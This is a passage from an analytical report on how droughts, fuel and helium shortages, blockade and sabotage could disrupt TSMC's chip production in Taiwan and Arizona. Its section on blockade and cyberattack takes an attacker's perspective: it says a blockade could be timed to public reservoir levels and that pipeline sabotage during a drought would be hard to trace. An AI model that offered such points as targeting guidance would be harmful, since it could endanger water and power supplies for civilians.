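| Two regions make half each, droughts always coincide | 10% | 10% | 2.0% |
| Two regions make half each, droughts unrelated | 19% | 1% | 2.0% |
| The same, with spare capacity and customers who can switch | 1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| One region makes the processors and the other packages them | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |

Splitting production between two regions can make very bad years much rarer, but it does not reduce the average loss. Droughts affect production more often, but each does half the damage. The benefit is smaller if the regions tend to have droughts in the same years. With a 10% yearly chance of drought in each region, both would be dry one year in a hundred if their droughts were independent. If a drought in one region meant a 30% chance of one in the other, both would be dry three years in a hundred.

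Spreading fabs across regions lowers the average loss only if each region has idle machines, its wafers suit the other region's customers, and those customers can switch in time. If customers could move only half of the affected orders, the average loss would be 1.1%.

The arrangement in the last row is worse than keeping everything in one place, because if neither stage has spare stock, a drought in either region holds up finished accelerators. A company that moves wafer production abroad but leaves packaging at home can therefore make its supply less safe.

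### Whether dry years coincide

Each of Taiwan's three recent droughts overlapped with a water shortage in another chipmaking country. The US government declared the first official shortage on the Colorado River in August 2021, a few months after Taiwan's reservoirs nearly emptied. South-western Korea and Tainan were both short of water in early 2023. In 2026, Hsinchu's water alert went to yellow, and Lake Mead and Lake Powell fell to record lows.

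The shortages overlap mainly because Arizona's lasts for years. Any drought in Taiwan in 2027 or 2028 will coincide with the cuts to Arizona's canal, whatever the weather in Arizona. Chance also plays a part, and climate may too. La Niña, a periodic cooling of the Pacific, tends to bring dry winters to the American south-west and drier springs to Taiwan. The overlaps have not yet caused any reported loss of chip output, partly because the Korean fabs are mostly near Seoul and Phoenix has so far coped with its water cuts.

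### What the other sites will make

The amount of money going to Arizona is a poor guide to when chips will come out. On 4 December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another US$100 billion at a groundbreaking in Phoenix, which could raise the total from US$265 billion to US$365 billion. According to EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026), the latest formal statements from TSMC and the US government still list the lower figure. When an analyst asked in July for a firm schedule for the previous US$100 billion, Wei replied that TSMC had a plan but did not have one, because the timing depends on the market and on customers.

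Taiwan will keep most of the capacity. TSMC has repeatedly said that most of its production and research will stay on the island (The Business Times, 2026). The construction plans are consistent with this, as 张 reports 13 plants planned in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Under the smaller Arizona plan of 2025, TSMC expected to have about 30% of its 2-nanometre and newer capacity in Arizona once it had finished building there (24/7 Wall St., 2025).

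Taiwan's share of advanced chip production can fall while its fabs need more water. Suppose TSMC makes 95 units of advanced chips in Taiwan and five abroad, and later makes 126 in Taiwan and 54 abroad. Taiwan's share drops from 95% to 70%, but its fabs make about a third more chips and need about a third more water if water use per chip stays the same. The world would then lose a smaller fraction of its advanced chips in a Taiwanese drought, but the drought would be harder for Taiwan to manage.

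Arizona will also be a generation behind Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because production engineers need to work closely with the research teams. When Arizona's second fab starts on 3 nanometres in 2027, Taiwan will have been making 2-nanometre chips for well over a year. Many AI processors use older processes, so Arizona's first fab can already make some of them, but it can't replace Taiwan's 2-nanometre production.

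Japan will not add 3-nanometre capacity until 2028. TSMC's German plant will make chips for cars and industrial equipment, so Europe adds almost nothing to the supply of AI processors. The plant could still help indirectly by giving carmakers a European supplier, which would let TSMC make fewer older chips in Taiwan during a drought with less harm to its customers.

South Korea is a different case because it already makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. That supply is also concentrated, and it still depends partly on Taiwan. Wei listed base dies, the chips at the bottom of each high-bandwidth memory stack, among the products that use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so some memory stacked in Korea first needs wafers from Tainan.

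### What Arizona still needs from Taiwan

Packaging is the clearest example. TSMC has announced packaging plants for Arizona, but sources differ on how many. The US government counts 12 factories after the July increase, and Arizona's commerce agency lists ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. TSMC had already announced two packaging plants in 2025. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC announces additional US$100 billion investment in Arizona* (2026) reported four more wafer fabs as well as packaging facilities. If the commerce agency's list is right, all four new factories will make wafers, and Arizona could produce many more processors than it can package.

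TSMC's Arizona fabs also depend on people in Taiwan. The company sent many engineers from Taiwan to start up the first Arizona fab, and the research teams that develop each new process are still in Taiwan.

Arizona's dependence on Taiwan for packaging and engineers matters much less in a drought than in a war. A packaging plant needs so little water that trucks could make up for a large cut in its supply, and engineers can travel during a drought. If a blockade closed Taiwan's ports and airports, Arizona's wafers could not reach the Taiwanese packaging plants, and the engineers best able to fix a difficult machine fault might be unable to reach the fab. Arizona could therefore operate almost independently in a drought, but not in a blockade until it can package its own chips.

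### Whether customers could switch

TSMC has few idle machines to switch to. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in July that customers had booked all of TSMC's Arizona capacity through the end of 2027. A year later, Wei said that packaging capacity was tight enough to limit customers' growth and that TSMC would welcome competitors taking some of the work.

Changing to another company takes much longer than changing sites. Wei estimated that it takes about five years to choose a technology, make test chips, prepare capacity and reach volume production. As the market leader, TSMC has an interest in making this sound hard, and a customer that already makes chips at Samsung or Intel could move faster. But even a two-year move would take too long to help in a six-month drought.

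Moving a design between two TSMC fabs that use the same process is easier, though customers normally still test chips from the new site before selling them. Within Taiwan, TSMC can also shift some capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. This helps TSMC respond to changes in demand more than to drought, because much of this capacity is in Tainan.

For now, AI chip supply resembles two regions with no spare capacity, and it also depends on packaging in Taiwan. Building in Arizona reduces the worst-case loss, but it will lower the average loss only when demand eases enough to leave machines idle, and a chipmaker has little reason to pay for idle machines. Intel's fabs in Chandler do not solve the water problem because greater Phoenix relies on the same rivers. The Texas site that TSMC is assessing would at least use different rivers.

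### How water depends on power and fuel

Every source of water for a fab needs electricity for pumping and treatment, so a long power cut in Taiwan would also stop the water supply.

Supplying the water takes little electricity, though. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs took in 361,000 tonnes of water a day in 2025. If each tonne needed one kilowatt-hour to deliver, the supply would draw a steady 15 megawatts. Desalinating all of it would take about 56 megawatts. The fabs themselves draw roughly 3,000 megawatts. A government with enough electricity to run the fabs could easily run their water supply too, provided the pumps and treatment works were on the protected circuits.

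The fuel for Taiwan's power stations comes by sea. Roussilhe and colleagues point out that Taiwan generates all its own electricity, with no cable to a neighbour. Close to half of it comes from imported gas, and the law has required importers to hold only about 11 days' supply. The country shut its last nuclear reactor in 2025. Chipmakers' electricity use has also grown faster than their water use. At the 16 electronics companies Roussilhe and colleagues studied, electricity use rose 53% from 2015 to 2020, or 8.9% a year, while water use rose 34%.

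TSMC's managers also seem to consider electricity a bigger weakness than water. When an analyst asked about electricity for AI in January 2026, they said Taiwan's power supply was their first concern, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Culpium, writing during the 2026 drought, also judged electricity the bigger weakness, and reported that President Lai Ching-te had suggested the government might restart nuclear reactors.

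In Arizona, the water supply depends on electricity, and some of the region's electricity depends on water. The Central Arizona Project canal has to lift Colorado River water more than 300 metres to reach Phoenix, which takes over a kilowatt-hour per tonne. The Palo Verde nuclear plant cools itself with treated sewage from the Phoenix area, and if Lake Powell fell much further, its dam would stop generating power. Arizona's gas, however, arrives by pipeline from other American states, so a closed sea lane would not cut it off.

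### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The war in Iran put the supply of electricity and helium to Taiwan's chipmakers at risk. In March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged a gas facility in Qatar, and the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, effectively closed. Qatar sells liquefied natural gas, which Taiwan burns for power, and extracts helium from the same gas fields. Fabs use helium to cool wafers and machines and to carry other gases. Hsinchu's water alert went to yellow on 12 March, so chipmakers had reason to worry about water at the same time.

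Taiwan was badly placed for a helium shortage because its chipmakers bought nearly 88% of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026). Qatar makes about 30% of the world's helium, and that supply was still missing in November (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026). Neon could replace helium, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much. The United States had sold its federal helium reserve in 2024.

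Chipmakers nevertheless kept working. In April TSMC said it had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, that the government had secured gas for power stations until at least the end of May, and that it expected no near-term disruption. It warned that higher prices for chemicals and gases might reduce its profits, but its gross margin rose from 66.2% to 67.7% in the next quarter. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

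CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026) described a world shortage seven months after the strikes. Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, said that one of its three suppliers had restricted the company's allocation. But a chemist told Marketplace in November that she had not heard of any plant shutting down.

Taiwan lost most of its usual helium supply, but the world lost less than a third, so Taiwanese buyers could turn to other sellers. A few containers of helium can cross the Pacific, but Hsinchu's fabs use about 98,000 tonnes of tap water a day and can get more only from places within reach of a pipe or a truck.

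China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*, read as a sign that Beijing expected the Gulf's troubles to last. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warned about relying on the United States instead of Qatar for helium.

The episode also changes how to judge a second site, because two places can be independent for one hazard and not for another:

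| Sites compared | Drought | Loss of gas from the Gulf | Blockade of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Tainan | Partly shared | Shared | Shared |
| Taiwan and South Korea or Japan | Mostly separate | Shared | Separate, unless the fighting spreads |
| Taiwan and Phoenix | Separate causes, but Arizona's shortage lasts years | Separate | Separate for wafers, shared for packaging |

South Korea and Japan also import almost all their gas by ship. A long closure of the Gulf could therefore strain the supply of logic chips from Taiwan and memory chips from South Korea at the same time, which a drought is unlikely to do.

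### Blockade, cyberattack and a damaged dam

A full blockade of Taiwan would stop chip exports at once. On the island, natural gas would run short before water. Taiwan has 11 days of gas and a month or more of coal, so the government would have to ration electricity within weeks. A full Shimen reservoir holds about three and a half months of supply. Fabs would also run out of imported chemicals, spare parts and perhaps helium. Because they could not export chips, they would have little reason to run, and the government would probably send the electricity to homes, hospitals and the armed forces.

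The order could be different in a dry spring. In the 2026 drought the Second Baoshan reservoir held only roughly ten days of Hsinchu's normal demand, about as long as the gas would last. Someone planning a partial blockade, such as inspections that delayed gas carriers for weeks, could check reservoir levels on a public website and time the blockade for March. Fuel would still be the main pressure, but the drought would leave the authorities less room to respond, because the pumps that move water to Hsinchu need the same scarce electricity and water trucks need diesel.

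A cyberattack on a water utility would have to last longer than two days to empty a TSMC fab's tanks, and most utilities can run valves and pumps by hand. In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation and the town kept its water. Falsified readings would be more dangerous, since poor-quality water could reach the fab before anyone noticed. An attacker could also target the fab's machines directly. In August 2018 malware spread through TSMC's equipment while staff were installing a new tool. It stopped some production for up to three days and cost about NT$2.6 billion.

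Damage to a dam would last much longer. When the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine collapsed in June 2023, its reservoir drained within days, and towns and irrigation canals lost a source that would take years to rebuild. Losing Shimen would leave Taoyuan short of water and take away Hsinchu's main reserve in a drought. Tainan draws on other reservoirs and would keep its supply. But an enemy willing to hit a dam above a city could also hit the substations that feed the fabs, which would stop production in seconds without drowning anyone. Sabotage of a pipeline during a drought is more likely than an attack on a dam, because it would be small and hard to trace, and the damage would be slow to repair.

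### How much weight to give water

Some analysts treat water as a strategic weakness, with good reason. A fab has no substitute for water and cannot import it in large amounts. Hsinchu's fabs depend on a few reservoirs and pipelines whose condition anyone can monitor, and a rival could add pressure when drought has already strained the supply. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs wants governments to recognise water as a strategic risk factor and monitor it across borders, because the damage would reach industries far from the drought. Events in spring 2026 support the worry that water, fuel and materials can come under strain together. However, no state is publicly known to have used water to pressure a chipmaker, and Taiwan's fabs have reported no lost output from drought.

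Others regard water as a minor risk beside war and energy, and a comparison of average losses supports them. In the Tainan scenario, a 30% water cut for three months reduced TSMC's yearly output by 2.3%. If that happened once in 30 years, the average loss would be under 0.08% a year. A blockade that stopped 90% of a year's output would cause the same average loss if its chance were only about one in 1,200 each year, and few people who study Taiwan would put the risk that low. But this comparison leaves out the cost of each remedy. A water company can build a pipeline or a reclaimed water plant for a few hundred million dollars and know what it will get, while spending that much would do little to protect against a blockade.

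Governments have kept fabs supplied by taking water from farmers and cutting off homes in rotation, and people accept that only as long as they think it fair. Domestic discontent has had little effect on fabs so far. The Hsinchu farmers' protest in 2026 did not get the irrigation gates reopened, and opponents have delayed a project only where they controlled something it needed, as Yeoju did with SK hynix's pipeline.

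The same bargain would be harder to justify for electricity. The fabs use perhaps a tenth of Taiwan's power, so keeping them running in a fuel shortage would mean noticeably longer blackouts for everyone else. Many Taiwanese also think the chip industry gives other countries a reason to defend the island, and some may put up with shortages because of that. They would have less reason to if the newest fabs were in Arizona, which may be partly why TSMC keeps saying that most of its production will stay in Taiwan.
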